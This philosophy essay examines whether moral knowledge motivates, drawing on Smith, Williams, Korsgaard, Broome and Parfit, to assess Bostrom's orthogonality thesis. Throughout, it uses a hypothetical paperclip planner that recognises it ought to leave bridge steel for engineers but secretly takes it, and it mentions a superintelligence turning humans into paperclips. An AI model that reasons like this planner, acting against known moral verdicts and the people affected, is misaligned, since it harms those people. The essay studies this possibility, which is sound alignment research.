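Smith has an argument for internalism that starts from what he calls a "striking fact" rather than from intuitions about amoralists: when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) gives the example of someone who sees no need to give to a bee-conservation charity until a volunteer explains the environmental effects of losing bees. The person then comes to believe that they should donate and becomes more motivated to do so.

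An internalist can easily explain why people's motivation changes when their moral judgment does, because the new judgment brings the new motivation with it. An externalist needs a separate motive to explain the change. Smith thinks that only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, could do this. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire, because the idea of rightness is part of what the person wants. A *de re* desire is directly for the things that make acts right, such as helping a friend.

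Smith objects that externalism gives a false picture of good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families and friends. Smith says that someone who cared only about doing right, and who helped a friend just because it was the right thing to do, would have "a fetish or moral vice".

Svavarsdóttir accepts that good people have a desire to be moral, but sees nothing wrong with it. They can have other moral concerns too, and can respond directly to someone who needs comfort. Their desire to be moral helps explain how they get from judging that they ought to do something to wanting to do it. The new desire may later become independent of the desire to be moral, so that a person who began helping others out of duty ends up caring about them for their own sake.

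According to Suikkanen's *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* (2023), the realist and externalist Russ Shafer-Landau has replied both that a desire to do the right thing is a respectable motive and that people often already have suitable *de re* desires. Suikkanen lists five kinds of externalist explanation, including virtues and desires to have the desires that match one's judgments, and doubts that any single argument could refute them all.

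In *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, Strandberg (2007) describes how the *de re* explanation would work. A woman refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that she ought to give and becomes motivated to give. She wanted to help people in need all along, and has only changed her mind about what would help. Cases where someone changes their view of what *makes* acts right are harder to explain. Strandberg suggests that a person who gives up egoism for altruism may already have some unselfish dispositions that the new view can activate, but concedes that we can't assume this in every case.

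Bosco questions whether *de dicto* motives are fetishistic at all. We normally see nothing wrong with wanting to do whatever is good for one's health. Also, sometimes a person's other motives all favor acting wrongly, and they do the right thing because they think it is right.

The externalists seem to have the stronger case. But even if Smith's argument were right, it would not help the realist much, because the striking fact concerns people who are already good and strong-willed. The planner isn't good, so its failure to follow its own judgments is consistent with that fact.

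### Where a moral motive would come from

The two kinds of desire have rough counterparts in machines. Suppose the designers subtract 4 million paperclips from the score of any plan that the planner's world-model classes as wrong. This modified version, the rightness planner, has something like a *de dicto* motive. Another team builds a bridge planner, which subtracts 4 million from the score of any plan that leaves a bridge unsafe. It has something more like a *de re* motive. Secretly buying the bridge steel would yield 9.1 million paperclips, but with the penalty both planners score it at 5.1 million. Scrap metal scores 6 million, so both choose scrap.

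Now suppose both world-models come to include the fact that melting the scrap is wrong too, because the fumes hurt animals whose suffering nobody had considered. A harmless plan that uses old wire would yield 5.5 million. The rightness planner lowers its score for scrap to 2 million and switches to wire. The bridge planner still scores scrap at 6 million and keeps melting it.

The realist expects a superintelligence to make moral discoveries, including some that no human has made, and to act on them. To do that, it would need either a motive like the rightness planner's or a set of *de re* motives that happened to fit whatever it discovered. Smith considers the rightness planner's kind of motive a fetish in a person, but it might be sensible to want a machine to have it.

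On most externalist views, though, moral knowledge would not produce this motive, which would have to come from somewhere else. Among externalists, Brink points to sympathy as a source in human beings, and Peter Railton emphasizes people's concern to be able to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint. The planner has neither, so its designers would have to build in a suitable motive, or its training would have to produce one. Lu similarly treats moral reasoning and the intention to do what is right as distinct capacities, and holds that an AI system would need both to have an ethics of its own.

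Shafer-Landau is an exception, because he thinks moral beliefs can motivate without the help of a desire. He still counts as an externalist because he thinks they don't always do so. They may fail to motivate someone who is exhausted or seriously depressed, for example, or who has overwhelming impulses to do something else. On this view, a machine might not need a separate desire to do right, but its moral beliefs would still need some way of affecting its choices. The planner's moral beliefs can affect its choices only by changing the expected number of paperclips.

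### Williams on reasons and motives

The term "internalism" is also used in a dispute about what reasons people have, which *Minds and Morals* (Sawyer 2014) separates from the debate about moral judgment and motivation. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could be motivated to do it, given the motives they already have. He called these motives the person's "motivational set", and reasons that depend on them *internal* reasons. He argued that there are no *external* reasons, which would apply to someone whatever their motives were.

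On Williams's view, people can have reason to do things they don't currently want to do. The planner might have an internal reason to buy a wire-cutting machine it has never heard of, because learning about the machine would lead it to want one. But if accurate information and sound deliberation would never lead it from caring about paperclips to caring about bridges, on this view it has no reason to leave the steel for the engineers.

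Unconditional internalism is about what happens in someone who makes a moral judgment, whether or not the judgment is true, while Williams's thesis is about which claims about reasons are true. Someone could accept either without the other. For instance, an externalist about moral judgment could agree with Williams that Patrick has no reason to help the strangers, but still hold that Patrick sincerely judges that he has a duty to help them.

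Williams's thesis implies that nobody has a reason that could not move them, which would give the realist a link between reasons and motivation. But on this view the planner has no reason to spare the bridge, and its motives are unchanged. The thesis also conflicts with realism, the first premise of the objection. The example stipulates that the planner's world-model is correct in its verdict that there is decisive reason not to take the steel. If Williams is right, that verdict is not true of the planner.

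So the realist has to reject Williams's thesis and defend external reasons, which would bind every agent, including those with no relevant motive. But then having a reason no longer guarantees that an agent could be moved by it, so the realist needs other support for the motivational premise.

A realist can keep both universal reasons and the link to motivation by supposing that moral facts can move anyone who knows them. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would have to be like this, and found the idea in Plato. On his reading, Plato's philosopher-kings can be trusted with unlimited power because knowing the Form of the Good makes them pursue it and overrules any contrary inclination. This would also give the realist the strength premise. But Mackie concluded that such values would be too strange to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now reject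 the idea that grasping what morality requires produces an overriding motive, and realists need not accept it. A realist who adopted it to refute Bostrom would be defending a much more controversial form of realism than most.

Smith offers a less extravagant view, on which what people have reason to do depends on what they would want themselves to desire if fully rational, and some desires are rationally required. If every fully rational agent would end up with the same desires about bridges, reasons could bind everyone and still be connected to motivation. A realist would have to show that this agreement extends to an agent that starts out wanting only paperclips. Even then, the realist would have shown only what the planner would want if it were fully rational, and it might never become so.

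## What it takes to recognize a reason

According to the motivational reply, a system could recognize a reason without being moved by it. But "recognizing" a reason can mean several different things, and the paperclip planner does only some of them.

### Four senses of recognition

Four senses matter here:

- *Prediction*: the system can forecast what people will call right or wrong.
- *Tracking*: the system's verdicts depend on the facts that make acts right or wrong, and change when those facts change.
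- *Sincere judgment*: the system really judges that it ought to do something.
- *Full appreciation*: the system sees its situation as a virtuous person would, so that considerations on the other side no longer count as reasons at all.

The planner is good at prediction, as its 70% estimate for an objection to the steel purchase shows. But prediction alone falls well short of recognizing a reason. If everyone in the town wrongly believed that bridges were no concern of theirs, the planner would correctly forecast that nobody would object.

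Tracking requires more than having the right answers to moral questions, since the planner could have copied those from an infallible adviser's list. Suppose instead that its world-model works them out from facts such as the state of the bridge and the number of people who cross it each day. If the engineers found other steel, its verdict would change. The planner would then track what makes the purchase wrong, even where public opinion didn't. A superintelligence could plausibly excel at this, since giving good moral advice requires the same ability.

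It is harder to say whether the planner makes sincere judgments. Its world-model contains an entry according to which there is decisive reason for the planner itself to leave the steel alone. This entry is a better candidate for a sincere judgment than anything the planner tells people, because the planner would say whatever led to the most paperclips. The planner draws conclusions from the entry, as people do from their beliefs. An externalist can therefore call the entry a judgment, but an unconditional internalist can't, because it doesn't motivate the planner.

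The idea of full appreciation comes from the philosopher John McDowell. In his view, a moral requirement "silences" a virtuous person's temptations rather than outweighing them. A virtuous person who sees a child drowning, for example, doesn't count the cost of ruined shoes as even a small reason to stay on the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to McDowell and Margaret Little. It says that motivation comes from a complete conception of the situation, informed by a wider understanding of how to live, so someone who isn't moved has failed to see something.

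This view would suit the realist. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) lists three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgments are beliefs about objective facts, they normally motivate people, and motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about means. McDowell keeps the first two and gives up the third. A realist who follows him can say that moral knowledge motivates people by itself and that other motives won't outweigh it.

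The planner lacks this full appreciation, since the 9.1 million paperclips count as much for it after the verdict as before. But many people lack it too. Someone who keeps a promise only after a struggle is still tempted to break it, yet we would normally say they knew all along what to do. If recognizing a reason requires full appreciation, people often fail to recognize their reasons, and it is unclear why skill at prediction and planning would help a machine do better.

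### Using moral words without the concept

Internalists have two main ways to deny that amoralists make sincere moral judgments. One comes from R. M. Hare, who thought people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence might tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people consider it wrong. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman (1999) describes such statements as effectively sociological claims.

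The amoralist can still disagree with the majority. Lenman compares an amoralist who interprets a society's moral code with an atheist who interprets Scripture. Either might think they do it better than the believers, and they might be right. But Lenman thinks that if an amoralist's verdicts differed dramatically from everyone else's, we would start to wonder what the amoralist was talking about.

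Hare's account doesn't fit a planner that tracks moral facts. When the planner's world-model classifies melting scrap as wrong because the fumes hurt animals nobody had considered, that classification doesn't describe what people think. An internalist could reply that it describes what people would conclude if they thought the matter through. But by stipulation the planner would be right even where people would never come to agree with it, and a sociological interpretation doesn't work in those cases.

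The other diagnosis is that the amoralist lacks the moral concept. Michael Smith defends it in *The Moral Problem* by analogy with a person blind from birth who uses a machine to feel through their skin how surfaces reflect light. This person applies colour words as reliably as anyone else. Some philosophers would still deny that they have mastered colour concepts, because they think mastery requires the ability to see colours. Smith's point is that using the words reliably doesn't settle whether someone has the concepts. An internalist can similarly say that mastering the word "right" requires being suitably motivated. In a line that Bromwich quotes, Smith says that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail."

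The analogy can also help the externalist. The blind person may know that stop signs would still be red if everyone called them orange, and that their colour has to do with light. These are true thoughts about redness, even if the person doesn't know what red looks like. We could say that the person has the concept of red but hasn't fully mastered it. The planner might likewise have true beliefs about reasons without knowing what it is like to be moved by them.

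Bromwich supports the internalist with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert identifies sofas as reliably as anyone, but he thinks they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse under much weight. He applies the word "sofa" correctly without understanding it. Bromwich concludes that externalists can't assume that an amoralist who sorts acts correctly into right and wrong understands moral judgments.

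Bromwich admits that the cases differ, because Albert says odd things about sofas while an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. This difference is important for machines. Albert's misunderstanding would lead him to false predictions, for instance about what happens when a heavy guest sits down, but the planner's supposed misunderstanding of morality never does.

In his main argument, Lenman imagines a planet of amoralists called Amorality. Its universities have departments of "moral scientists", who are much better than we are at discovering the moral facts. The inhabitants find the results interesting, as we might find astrophysics interesting, but nobody acts on them. Lenman considers this story preposterous, and argues that it shouldn't be if externalism is true. He also points out that the inverted-commas use of "good" depends on other people using the word in earnest.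 If everyone used "good" to mean only "what others consider good", it would mean "what others consider that others consider good", and so on without end.

The regress doesn't affect the planner, which lives among people who use moral words sincerely and tracks more than their opinions. A realist also can't easily dismiss the story of the planet. If moral facts hold regardless of what anyone wants, it is not obvious why creatures who don't care about them couldn't investigate them. Lenman would take this as a reason to doubt the externalist kind of realism, which is his target. But a realist who agrees with Lenman has to explain why only those with a particular attitude can know facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes.

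Another of Lenman's examples helps show what the planner might lack. Suppose the inhabitants of Amorality don't eat, but their scientists study a property, G, that happens to belong to all and only delicious things. According to Lenman, the scientists have not been studying deliciousness, which isn't one of their concepts, and they can never know that G things are "yummy". This seems right. Similarly, the planner may know exactly which acts are wrong and still not know something about wrongness that people know.

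### What a system would lose

Suppose, then, that the internalist is right and the planner has no genuine moral concepts. Dung argues that this doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, even if we accept unconditional internalism:

1. Unconditional internalism is a claim about what must be true before we can say that someone makes a moral judgment. It is not an empirical hypothesis about what moral judgments cause.
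2. Internalists usually accept that there could be people, even professors of moral philosophy, who have an excellent theoretical understanding of morality and no motivation to follow it. They only deny that these people make genuine moral judgments.
3. Internalists deny this because the supposed judgments don't play the right motivational role. The people's intelligence has nothing to do with it.
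4. We can therefore say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns all humans into paperclips. Internalism implies that it doesn't make a genuine moral judgment, but allows that it could exist.

As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting."

Some internalists would object to the first step because they think the content or nature of a moral belief guarantees motivation, at least under certain conditions, so the link doesn't depend only on what we call a moral judgment. But they too have to account for the state in the planner's world-model that supports all the usual inferences and doesn't motivate. If they say this state lacks the content of a real moral belief, the question is again whether a highly capable system would need a state with that content.

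The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. If lacking the genuine concept made a system worse at prediction or planning, a sufficiently capable system would have to acquire the concept, and with it the motivation.

We can test this by replacing the phrase "there is decisive reason not to" throughout the planner's world-model with a meaningless label, "Q", while keeping all the phrase's connections to the rest of the model. The planner can still infer from Q, together with what it knows about engineers and judges, that somebody will probably object if it buys the steel openly. Every plan keeps its expected yield, so the planner makes the same choice. Whatever the concept adds to these connections, the planner doesn't need it for planning. If, as an internalist might answer, having the concept just consists in having the connections, then the planner has the concept and is still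 unmoved, which unconditional internalism rules out.

The same is true of deliciousness. A machine that tracked G accurately could plan menus that kept a restaurant chain's customers coming back, even though it wouldn't know that the food was delicious.

A better objection concerns how the planner learns to track moral facts. McDowell suggests that an outsider who neither shares nor understands a community's concerns might be unable to work out how its moral words apply to new cases. The acts that people call kind may have nothing in common that the outsider could detect. If so, tracking these facts might require some of the appreciation that the planner lacks.

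The planner could get around this by modelling someone who does care. To classify a new case, it would predict how a kind, well-informed person would respond and record the answer. The modelled person would be moved by the animals' suffering, for example, while the action selector would still choose actions only by the expected number of paperclips. A critic might say that a perfect model of a caring person *is* a caring person, so something inside the system does recognize the reason and is moved by it. But that person would have no control over what the system does with the steel.

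A critic could still insist that genuine moral knowledge is an intellectual achievement, so a planner without it isn't superior to humans in every field and therefore isn't a superintelligence. But the planner would still have all its skill at prediction and planning, and Bostrom's thesis is about that kind of skill.

### The argument from predicting people

Some critics think that a capable system would have to comprehend morality to predict human behaviour. Their argument has three premises. The first is that there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who comprehends them. The second is that human behaviour depends on these truths so much that nobody can predict it accurately without comprehending them at some level. The third is that a system whose goals affect people has to predict their behaviour, since people will try to stop plans that harm them. The critics conclude that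 a paperclip maximizer would come to comprehend morality by studying human beings, and would then change its plans to avoid harming anyone.

The critics direct this argument at Bostrom's fallback defence, which appeals to a missing faculty. If they are right, a system without this faculty would be bad at predicting people, and so bad at achieving any goal that people might obstruct.

Even if we accept all three premises, a system wouldn't need to predict people if its project was too small for anyone to notice, or so remote that they noticed too late. It also wouldn't need to if it was so powerful that nothing people did could stop it, which is the case that worries Bostrom most.

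The more serious problem is that knowing what other people value is different from judging it valuable. A caterer who isn't religious can learn which dishes observant guests will refuse, and can even get unfamiliar cases right, without thinking that anyone ought to refuse them. Similarly, the planner needs to know that the engineers think the bridge matters and what they will do about it, but it doesn't need to share their view.

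A forecaster often doesn't need the moral truth. If the engineers wrongly think that melting scrap is harmless, the planner should predict from their opinion that they won't object. The truth becomes useful when people are likely to discover it. A planner that knows about the animals can anticipate that the public will turn against scrap in ten years, and buy wire before the price goes up. So very accurate prediction may require tracking the moral facts, as the second premise holds, but the planner already tracks them without being moved.

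The critics could rescue their argument by showing that a system can't represent what others value without coming to value it somewhat. This has some plausibility for humans, since vividly imagining someone's pain often makes us want to relieve it. But the critics would have to show that every possible design works this way, including designs like the planner's, in which the action selector uses the world-model only to count paperclips. Even then, the new motive might be too weak to change the system's plans.

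They could also interpret the first premise more strongly, so that the moral truths motivate anyone who tracks them at all. The argument would then be valid, and the planner would be impossible. But the argument would depend almost entirely on the first premise. The point about prediction would only support the knowability premise, by showing that capable systems have to track moral facts.

### Reasons and "shmeasons"

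So far the planner has only ranked plans by a number, and a realist might say that it doesn't really deliberate. A more sophisticated system could deliberate by considering what counts for and against each plan, criticizing its past choices and revising its policies. But it could do all this in terms of *shmeasons*, where a shmeason for an act is a consideration that shows the act would lead to more paperclips. The system "shmought" to do what it has most shmeason to do.

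This system and the realist can agree about every fact about reasons. Both accept that there is decisive reason to leave the steel for the engineers and decisive shmeason to take it. The system can still ask why reasons rather than shmeasons should guide what it does.

The philosopher Matti Eklund has developed the general problem. In *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, Golub gives a version in which a community's concepts guide action and shape social life just as our normative concepts do, but refer to something else. This is a problem for realists who think that reality itself favours our ways of valuing and acting, because the community can match anything they say in support of our concepts with a parallel claim about its own. If the realist says that we ought to be guided by reasons, the community can agree, and add that it shmought to be guided by shmeasons.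 Shamik Dasgupta raises a related difficulty for realists who think that normative properties are not part of the natural world. He asks why such a property should have any authority over what we do.

The realist's most direct answer is that the system's question is easy. If "should" has its ordinary meaning, then the system should be guided by reasons, because that is what there is most reason to do. If the system means "shmould", it has changed the subject. Being able to mirror the realist's words doesn't make the two concepts equally good. An astrologer can say that the stars recommend astrology, but this doesn't make astrology as good as astronomy.

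This answer may be enough to defend realism. If there really are reasons, they apply to the shmeason system whether or not it cares about them, even if there is a rival concept. But the answer doesn't give the system a motive. The system already agrees that it ought to leave the steel, but it is guided by what it shmought to do. The comparison with astrology also fails here, because astrologers make false predictions and could learn from them, whereas the shmeason system has made no mistake of that kind.

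Another answer is that the rival concept is impossible, perhaps because any concept that plays the guiding role of "ought" thereby refers to what one ought to do. "Shmought" would then mean "ought", and the system would be wrong when it concluded that it shmought to take the steel. This would help the realist a great deal, because the system would have a false belief that better reasoning might correct. But it would be strange if a word defined in terms of paperclips meant something else because of how the system uses it. Even if it did, the system could stop using the word and rank plans by expected paperclips, as the original planner does, and it would then have no false belief to correct.

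In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) changes his account of what is special about moral concepts. He gives up his earlier view that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves use, since ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He now holds that moral concepts, as he understands them, are distinctive because they are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world. This structure includes causal order in space and time, and agents who can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. A superintelligence could surely grasp all that, so Smith's view supports the claim that it could acquire moral concepts. But the shmeason system already has them and doesn't use them to decide what to do.

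Smith also argues that the nature of agency makes every reflective agent subject to moral requirements. McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, similarly looks for the authority of "ought" in something agents do, analysing the authoritative concept by appeal to the norms that constitute the activity of selecting options non-arbitrarily. On this approach, reasons could have an authority that shmeasons lack, because anyone who engages in the activity is answerable to its norms. To use this against Bostrom, a realist would have to show that a highly capable planner must engage in that activity and couldn't do so while remaining unmoved by what the norms require.

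## Whether full rationality or agency requires being moved

Someone who agrees that there is decisive reason to leave the bridge steel for the engineers, and then takes it without any reluctance, seems irrational. This may be the realist's best argument for the motivational premise. The realist would have to claim only that knowledge of reasons moves those who are fully rational, whereas unconditional internalists think it moves everyone. One would expect a superintelligence to be more rational than anybody.

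Philosophers in Kant's tradition have argued at length that full rationality includes being moved by what one knows there is reason to do, but they have said much less about whether a system that predicts and plans extremely well must be rational in that sense.

### Korsgaard on doubts about motivation

Hume wrote that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," which could summarize the motivational reply. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argued that doubts about whether reason can motivate us have no independent force.

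Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* sets out Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason can determine which ends to pursue, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason can move us without help from a desire. She accepts that genuine reasons for action "must be capable of motivating rational persons." Plenty of people hear moral reasons and feel nothing, but this doesn't support Hume on its own, because rage, grief or illness can stop someone from responding to a reason they recognize. When a consideration fails to motivate someone, either it isn't a reason for them or they are being irrational, and we can't tell which from their lack of motivation. To find out, we would have to know whether reason can determine which ends to pursue, which is a question about content. Korsgaard concludes that motivational scepticism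 always rests on content scepticism.

A person can also know how to achieve an ordinary end and not be moved to do it. Suppose a man wants to be rid of his toothache, knows that a dentist could cure it today, isn't afraid of dentists and has nothing better to do, and still isn't moved to go. Hume would have to say that the man doesn't really want a cure, or wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks he could be irrational, and calls this "true irrationality." She says we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends but is never moved to take them.

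Korsgaard compares being moved by a good reason to being convinced by a sound argument, and holds that neither needs a special psychological mechanism, only rationality. Russell replies that acting on a reason sets the body in motion and believing a conclusion doesn't, so Korsgaard still has to explain where the motive force comes from. Saying that rational agents respond to their reasons doesn't explain it, because that is just what a Kantian means by calling them rational.

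A programmer would ask Russell's question too, because an instruction to make the planner respond to reasons "insofar as it is rational" doesn't specify what to build. The rightness planner subtracts 4 million paperclips from the score of any wrong plan, which is the sort of mechanism Russell wants. Without something like it, the verdict in the planner's world-model changes only its predictions.

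Even if Korsgaard is right, she is arguing against anyone who infers from a person's being unmoved that the person has no reason. Defenders of the motivational reply don't infer this. They can agree that there is decisive reason to leave the steel and that a fully rational agent would leave it. They can say the planner shows the true irrationality that Korsgaard insists is possible.

Her requirement is that a reason can move any agent that has it, is aware of it and is rational. The planner has the reason, and we can grant that it is aware of it, but nothing in its design would let the reason move it, so the planner isn't rational. A critic who concludes instead that the planner would leave the steel has to assume that it is rational, and its skill at prediction and planning doesn't show this.

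Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, interprets the requirement in much the same way, as a possible limit on who counts as a rational agent rather than on what counts as a reason. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in the *Introduction* to a collection on practical reason, say that followers of Hume, Aristotle and Kant all accept some version of the requirement, on which a normative reason is something that would motivate me if I thought about it fully rationally and with full knowledge. They disagree about how much full rationality includes.

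Velleman also explains why it is hard to settle that disagreement in the realist's favour. Anyone who says that rational agents care about morality has to justify including morality in the definition of rationality. One could try to avoid this by saying only that rational agents are inclined to do whatever reasons support. This is hard to deny, but Velleman points out that it is trivial until somebody says what counts as a reason, like telling a hunter to pursue "the quarry" without naming an animal. The planner has the missing information, since we stipulated that its world-model identifies the reasons correctly. It still lacks the inclination to act on them, and defining rationality to include that inclination would not give it one.

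### The enkratic requirement

A critic might do better with a more modest idea of rationality, which only requires an agent's attitudes to fit together. Very capable systems might well need to be coherent in this way. One proposed requirement of coherence, the *enkratic requirement*, applies directly to the planner. Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, states it roughly as the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. People violate it when, for example, they believe they ought to see a doctor about a lump but don't intend to go.

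The enkratic requirement concerns beliefs about what one ought to do, whether or not they are true. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome rejects the view that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, and presents this requirement as the element of truth in that view.

If the verdict in the planner's world-model is a belief, then the planner violates the requirement, since it believes it ought to leave the steel but intends to take it. This is a more serious charge than ignoring a reason, because the planner is failing by its own judgment.

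There are two ways to state the requirement:

- *Narrow scope*: if you believe you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that, if you believe you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow version, someone who believes he ought to commit a murder is rationally required to intend it. Broome favours the wide version, which rules out only the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention. He can satisfy the wide version by giving up the belief.

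The planner can also take the steel and satisfy the wide-scope requirement. If it replaces the verdict with the meaningless label Q, every plan's expected yield stays the same, but the planner no longer believes that it ought to leave the steel. Broome adds that one may not drop such a belief *on the grounds that* one lacks the intention. But a planner whose designers used Q from the start would never have had the belief.

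Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, objects to wide-scope requirements because thinking moves in a particular direction. She imagines a chef who won't tell you to add salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms, since you might have put in olives by mistake. Nobody could cook from a recipe that says only that you should either add salt or already have made the mistake with the olives. This is a good point about people trying to work out what to do, since they want to know the next step. But the planner isn't following this recipe, and even the clearest recipe guides only someone who is following it.

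Coherence also makes demands on the planner that have nothing to do with morality. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, describes an assassin who intends to kill her victim in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. It would be incoherent of her not to intend to use one, even though she has no good reason to use it. Similarly, the planner aims at as many paperclips as possible, believes that buying the steel in secret would yield the most, and believes that it ought not to buy it. It acts against its belief about what it ought to do if it buys the steel, and fails to take what it believes is the best means to its aim if it doesn't. It could become coherent by giving up either the aim or the belief, and coherence doesn't favour one over the other.

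Would a highly capable agent satisfy the enkratic requirement? Some kinds of coherence seem to come with capability. An agent that gives both rain and dry weather a 70% chance will plan badly. An agent that prefers wire to scrap, scrap to steel and steel to wire might pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods it started with.

Something like enkrasia is also useful. A planner that concludes "I ought to order wire today" but doesn't order any will make fewer paperclips. But here "ought" expresses a conclusion about how to get paperclips, like "shmought" in the language of shmeasons. If the planner acted on its beliefs about what there is most *reason* to do, it would make 3.1 million fewer paperclips in the steel case alone. The need to plan well therefore explains why a machine would act on the conclusions of its planning, but not why it would act on moral verdicts.

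One could also try to derive the enkratic requirement from instrumental rationality. On this proposal, someone who settles what they ought to do, all things considered, already intends to do whatever they ought, and the particular act is a means of carrying out that intention. This would help the realist if the planner had such an intention. But the planner doesn't, so on this proposal it has no all-things-considered belief about what it ought to do, and there is no such intention for instrumental rationality to apply to.

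Engineers could build a machine that uses a single "ought" both for its verdicts about what there is reason to do and for its conclusions about how to achieve its goals. If both fed into whatever produces its actions, the machine would be moved by its verdicts about reasons. The orthogonality thesis is consistent with such machines, and rules out only the claim that every highly capable system must be one.

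Even a system that knew it was incoherent might have no reason to change. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, looks for a satisfactory argument that the requirements of rationality give us reasons to satisfy them, and finds none.

### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is coherent. He has no false beliefs that would explain his indifference. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he himself will feel the pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

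Partly because of such cases, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. He allows that the man may lack a sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality requires.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite lesson in the essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. If the man were really rational, the blogger argues, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Likewise, a system millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. A defender of the thesis might answer that such a system could have only instrumental rationality. The blogger replies that instrumental rationality is just one part of general rationality, and that we have no more reason to expect a superintelligence to be rational only about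 means than to expect it to be rational only about objects that aren't black holes.

The comparison with black holes has the same weakness as the one with evolution. Bad reasoning about black holes would lead to false predictions, but Parfit's man makes none, so it isn't clear which method would correct him.

A commenter on the essay makes a similar point. The commenter is apparently the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, since they mention a paper of his as their own. They distinguish procedural rationality, which includes weighing competing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. The first roughly corresponds to intelligence and the second to wisdom. The man in the Tuesday example may be procedurally rational and still "objectively crazy."

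The commenter compares possible beliefs to a spider web with many centres, each a fully coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker towards one of these centres, but nothing marks which centres are true, so a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach the truth. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning does more than make our beliefs coherent. It also lets us grasp deep new truths about what is possible and necessary, so it could also let us grasp truths about what is worth pursuing. The commenter suggests that false views about possibility may turn out to be incoherent, in which case reasoning can expose them. False moral views don't seem to be incoherent.

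In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) defends realism on the same basis. We can imagine aliens who sincerely and consistently think that pain is good. Chappell thinks that they are wrong but that nothing in the structure of their views shows it. On Chappell's account, moral knowledge is available to people with a fitting or "substantively rational" psychology, which reasoning alone doesn't provide. Such people respond to the reasons there really are and desire what really is desirable.

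A realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis without giving up any part of realism. One commenter on the essay describes the distinction as Parfit's own view. Another points out that Parfit used the example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays against subjectivism, the view that rational action just means acting on consistent beliefs and preferences. Assuming that any sufficiently intelligent agent would be rational in Parfit's richer sense begs the question against the orthogonality thesis. Bentham's Bulldog agrees in the comments that the issue is how probable an intelligent but misguided system is, not whether one is possible.

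However, the web is mostly an argument against knowability. A system that started from paperclips would end up with a coherent but false view about what matters. The planner already has the correct view, so its case differs from that of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If that man believed he had decisive reason to care about next Tuesday's pain and still didn't care, he would be incoherent too.

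Realists who want to allow for the planner therefore can't just call it procedurally rational. If intelligence included every kind of coherence, it would include enkrasia, so a highly intelligent system that recognized its reasons would act on them or stop believing in them. The commenter's match between intelligence and procedural rationality can only be rough. Intelligence includes the kinds of coherence that make predictions accurate and plans effective, but the enkratic requirement, applied to verdicts about reasons, doesn't seem to be one of them.

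Worsnip treats immorality similarly. Philippa Foot argued that someone who rejects morality may be a villain but need not be inconsistent, and concluded that morality doesn't give everyone reasons. Worsnip replies that this shows only that the villain may be coherent. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat and that all the experts are part of a conspiracy may also be coherent, but is still irrational given the evidence. Worsnip holds that grossly immoral people are irrational in this substantive way unless they have some innocent excuse for their ignorance. They may still be coherent, unless they act against their own judgment of what they ought to do.

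Errol Lord would not call the planner irrational. He thinks rationality only requires us to respond to reasons we "possess", and that possessing a reason involves being at least somewhat disposed to act on it. Worsnip objects that this would also excuse the flat-earther, who isn't disposed to believe the experts. The objection seems right, but the planner takes the steel whether Lord or Worsnip is correct.

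### Whether taking the means already involves being moved

So far the planner has counted as skilled at choosing means, whatever its failings about ends. Korsgaard's later paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) argues against this division. She observes that most philosophers take it for granted that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have not said what this requirement is based on. She holds that there can be no such requirement unless there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

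A critic of Bostrom could appeal to means-end reasoning. Working out that a dentist would cure a toothache is different from being moved to go, so anyone who reliably takes the means to their ends is responding to a requirement of reason. The planner reliably takes the means to making paperclips, so reason can already move it. The critic could then ask why reason can't also move it in its choice of ends.

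Cullity and Gaut support part of this argument. They say that the instrumental norm binds us whatever we want. If I want an end and see an acceptable means to it, I must either be motivated to take the means or give up the end, even if I have no desire to be instrumentally rational. So at least one requirement of practical reason doesn't depend on desire, and perhaps others don't either.

Not everyone accepts that there is such a norm. *Against All Reason?* proposes that a satisfactory version must be one that we could reasonably expect agents to follow and that they could violate, and argues that no version meets both conditions. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that there seems to be no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely happens to desire.

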